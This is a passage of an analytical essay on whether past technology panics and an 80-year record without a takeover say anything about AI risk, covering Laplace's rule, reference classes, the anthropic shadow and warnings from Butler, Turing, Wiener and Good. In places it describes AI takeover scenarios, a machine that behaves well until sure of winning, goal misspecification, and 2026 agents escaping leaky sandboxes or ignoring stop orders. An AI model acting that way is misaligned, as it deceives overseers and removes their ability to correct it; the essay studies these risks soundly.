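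- In 2011 newspapers reported that Russian hackers had damaged a water pump in Illinois. In fact a contractor on a trip to Russia had logged in to check the system, and the pump had failed for an unrelated reason.

Thierer thinks such scares spread because bad news sells, researchers want grants and politicians want to look concerned. He also warns that people who hear too many false alarms stop listening to well-founded ones.

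In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, the psychologist Amy Orben (2020) explains why the scares keep coming back. The paper begins with an American paediatrician who concluded in 1941 that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to radio and cinema crime dramas. In Orben's account, a new technology worries parents, and politicians take up the worry but leave scientists to find the answer. The scientists start almost from scratch because they have no general theory of how technologies affect people. Before they finish, a newer technology arrives and people worry about that instead.

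Marc Andreessen applies the pattern to AI. In a passage that bakingpixel's *a16z* (2023) reprints, he adds that this isn't the first panic about AI. Andreessen (2023) also says that people own and control AI like any other technology, but the two sides disagree about whether people will keep that control.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, relies less on history. He told reporters in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that AI taking over the world is only science fiction, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He argued that current AI isn't clever enough to control humanity, and that progress is too gradual for an all-powerful machine to appear suddenly. He also said that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building a jet. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that earlier that month he blamed the year's incidents on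 leaky sandboxes, the supposedly sealed environments in which companies test AI.

Thierer and Orben together support the claim that if fear of new technology spreads for reasons that have little to do with the danger, we can learn very little about AI from the present alarm. This is a stronger claim than "people were wrong before", and it seems right, but it doesn't favour either side. If people panic about 90% of harmless technologies and 90% of dangerous ones, a panic doesn't change the odds that a technology is dangerous.

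Orben's account also implies that a fear can fade without having been false. She finds that people usually stop worrying because something newer distracts them, not because evidence reassures them. Thierer's own example of Gmail illustrates this. Critics objected in 2004 that Google would scan users' messages to choose advertisements, and by 2012 about 425 million people used it. Thierer says that people adapted their expectations of privacy, but that doesn't mean they found they had lost none. Other fears, such as the year 2000 bug, faded partly because people had acted on them.

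Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, answers accusations like Thierer's by pointing out that AI researchers and executives have careers and shares that depend on unobstructed development. Both sides have something to gain, so their arguments have to be judged on grounds other than motive.

### Eighty years without a takeover

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how much reassurance a clean record should give. By his rule of succession, after *n* cases without an event, the estimated chance of it in the next case is

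1 / (*n* + 2)

The rule assumes that, before any cases are seen, every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. This is equivalent to adding two imaginary cases to the record, one with the event and one without. After ten cases without the event, the estimated chance of it happening in the next case is 1/12, or about 8%, and after a hundred it is about 1%.

The US Army unveiled ENIAC, one of the first general-purpose electronic computers, in 1946. The 80 years from then through 2025 passed without a takeover, so the rule gives a 1/82, or 1.2%, chance of one in the following year. With *n* = 80, the chance over the next *m* years is *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1), or 24% for 25 years and 50% for 80. Even if we accept the rule, 80 years without a takeover is only mildly comforting.

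We shouldn't accept the rule here, because it assumes that the event had the same chance of happening in every case. The fact that a baby has never crashed a car is no evidence of how he will drive at eighteen. Similarly, a payroll computer of the 1960s would not have seized power, whether or not a much more capable machine would one day do so. Those years could not have gone otherwise, so they don't belong in the count. If we remove all 80, the rule gives 1/2. That is the value it starts with when there is no evidence, so it doesn't show that the danger is 50%.

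If LeCun is right that today's AI isn't clever enough to control humanity, that already explains why no machine has done so. His supporters therefore can't also use the absence of a takeover as evidence that a cleverer machine would be harmless.

The record is better evidence about timing. Clubic's *IA : non, le bain de sang dans l'emploi n'aura pas lieu* summarises an interview in which LeCun recalls that technology companies promised self-driving cars in the mid-2010s, and says that we still don't have them ten years later. That is a little harsh, since driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several cities, but they came later and spread more slowly than promised. Forecasters have repeatedly expected capable machines too soon, which is a reason to doubt anyone who names a year, but is not evidence about what such machines will do when they arrive.

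### Which past to count

The answer also depends on which earlier cases we compare AI with, known as the reference class. If the event has happened *s* times in *n* cases, Laplace's rule becomes (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). Here it is for four classes that people have compared with AI:

| Past cases | Event | Record | Estimate for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten new media, from writing to social media | Collapse of society | 0 in 10 | 8% |
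| Computers, 1946–2025 | Takeover | 0 in 80 years | 1.2% a year |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945–2025 | Use in war | 1 in 81 years | 2.4% a year |
| Four other human species that shared the planet with ours | Extinction | 4 in 4 | 83% |

The last row covers Neanderthals, Denisovans and the small humans of Flores and Luzon. Scientists still disagree about how much our ancestors contributed to their extinction. The row represents the worry that a more capable competitor can be fatal without meaning any harm. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem, because gorillas now survive only if people let them.

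These estimates concern different events, so averaging them or picking one as the chance of an AI disaster would be a mistake. They show how easily someone can get the answer they want by choosing the class first.

Comparing past fears with present ones makes more sense if we ask which features of each case produced its outcome. Radios can't make plans, and nuclear weapons can destroy cities but have no aims. Our ancestors had aims, but nobody had designed them or could switch them off. AI agents act and plan, and people design them, so each comparison leaves out something important.

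Thierer partly accepts this. He describes four responses to a risky technology: prohibition, regulation in advance, resilience (preparing people to cope) and adaptation (learning by trial and error). Society adapts to hammers, although people sometimes hurt themselves or others with them. But he concedes that prohibition may be right for a few things, such as private ownership of uranium, because the possible damage is catastrophic. We can't tell from past false alarms about comics and websites whether advanced AI is more like hammers or uranium.

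LeCun's comparison with jets has a similar gap. Aircraft became very safe largely because investigators studied each crash and engineers corrected the cause. The same method works for AI if people can still make corrections after it fails.

Orben warns against using her history to predict what a new technology will do, though sceptics might want to cite it. She writes that the future is often too different from the past, and that a harmful technology is "just a matter of time". She also cites the technology scholar David Collingridge, who observed that by the time a technology's harms are plain, it is usually too entrenched to control easily. He preferred technologies that people can easily correct. Orben does not recommend bans, and she thinks the precautionary principle is too extreme because it requires developers to prove first that a technology is harmless.

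### Disasters that leave nobody to count them

People can look back only on a history they survived. This is an observation selection effect, in which the way we get our evidence hides some possible outcomes.

Suppose 10,000 planets each have a 5% chance every year of a disaster that kills everyone. After a century, about 59 planets still have inhabitants (10,000 × 0.95¹⁰⁰). A historian on any of them finds a hundred years without a disaster, applies Laplace's rule and estimates the danger at about 1% a year, a fifth of the true figure. Every surviving historian makes this underestimate because the planets that had a disaster have no historians left. If the disasters had been floods that some people survived, historians on those planets would have recorded them, and the estimates would have been about right on average.

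Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this gap in the record the "anthropic shadow" in 2010. The philosopher Teruji Thomas, among others, denies that it biases our estimates. One reason to doubt the bias is that survival is itself evidence of safety. If there were also 10,000 perfectly safe planets, they would have 10,000 historians with clean records, compared with 59 on the dangerous ones. A historian with a clean record who didn't know which kind of planet she lived on should then be fairly confident that it was safe.

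The selection effect matters less for AI than this dispute might suggest. A dictatorship like the one in *Colossus* would leave many people alive to report it, so we would know if one had existed. No early computer could have killed everyone, so we don't need a selection effect to explain why none did.

A common reply is that a world at high risk of a fatal accident should also have many smaller, visible ones, since most dangers come in several sizes. The false alarms of 1979 to 1983 were a visible sign of the risk from nuclear weapons. The safety researcher Rohin Shah expects AI systems to fail in lesser ways before they fail in ways that could cause extinction, and expects people to learn from the lesser failures. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) quote him in *AI Risk Skepticism* and answer that this is not necessarily true, since nobody knows how fast AI will improve or how a future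 system might fail.

Shah's expectation looks reasonable so far. The agents of 2026 failed in visible ways, and the testers then changed their methods. But people who use this reply now have to count those incidents as warning signs. The reply would also fail against a machine that behaved well until it was sure of winning, because it would make no smaller attempts first.

### Four warnings that came from argument

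Not every warning about machines began as a film plot, and the older ones are easier to examine because their authors gave reasons.

The future novelist Samuel Butler was a sheep farmer in New Zealand when he published the letter "Darwin among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper in 1863. He had read Darwin, and argued that machines were developing much faster than animals ever had, with people doing the selecting. In time, people would be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to look after us because they would need us to feed and repair them. He ended by demanding the destruction of every machine, though it's hard to tell how serious he was.

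Alan Turing cited Butler in a lecture in 1951. He thought that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He said we should expect them to take control at some stage. He didn't mention hatred in his argument, but he also didn't explain how the machines would take control. Being cleverer than someone doesn't automatically put you in charge of them. In a radio talk the same year, he imagined people keeping machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments.

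The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1960 he gave a more exact warning in the journal *Science*. If a machine acts too fast for us to interfere, he wrote, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want. He imagined a machine that learns military strategy from a war game. If the rules for winning do not match what the country wants, the machine may follow them and win on points with a strategy that destroys the country.

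Arthur Samuel, whose draughts program had learned to play better than he could, replied to Wiener in *Science* later that year. He argued that a machine has no will and that nothing comes out of it that people haven't put in. Andreessen's comparison of AI with a toaster makes much the same point. That argument is a good answer to stories about machines that turn malicious, but a poor one to Wiener, who worried about what people would put in.

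I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added the idea of a feedback loop in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, a process he called an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. The danger in his argument is that the machine might not be docile enough, which could happen even if it had no ill will.

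Good's intelligence explosion isn't inevitable. Suppose the first machine improves its successor by one unit, and each later improvement is half the size of the one before. The total gain then approaches two units but never passes it (1 + ½ + ¼ + …). If each improvement is instead 10% larger than the last, the total has no limit. Good gave no measurements to show which case applies. He also thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist by the end of the twentieth century, but none did.

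None of the four arguments requires machines to hate people. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, reports that nearly all careful writers on superintelligence dismiss the robot uprising and worry about machines that pursue some aim without regard for us. Eden complains that critics often attack the plot of *The Terminator* instead, and sometimes attribute it to writers who have explicitly rejected it. Showing that that plot is implausible therefore does not refute Wiener's argument.

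### The same dispute in 2026

Good's argument now has supporters inside the industry. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, warned that future models could automate AI research and improve themselves, and that humanity may lose control of the process. He also thinks a good outcome is possible if companies change course.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, is gloomier. He says in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that building it with current methods would go "catastrophically wrong". He also says the median AI researcher surveyed by AI Impacts puts the chance that the technology kills everyone at something like 10%. The median in the group's 2023 survey was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording, which suggests that the researchers hadn't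 worked out their estimates carefully.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, takes a position between Scher's and LeCun's. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) responds to Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, who had said on television that the human species might not be here in five years. Marcus accepts that AI already does harm and poses many real risks, but he calls the end-of-the-world scenarios absurd fantasies and thinks constant attention to them has made matters worse.

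Coxon at least gave a date, which most films don't. Yet if people are still here in 2031, the two sides will have learned little. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% already expects survival with 90% confidence, so survival would favour someone who puts the chance at zero by odds of only 10 to 9. If extinction happened, nobody would be left to record it. Forecasts about smaller events, such as how often AI agents will ignore an order to stop in next year's tests, would show sooner whose predictions are better.
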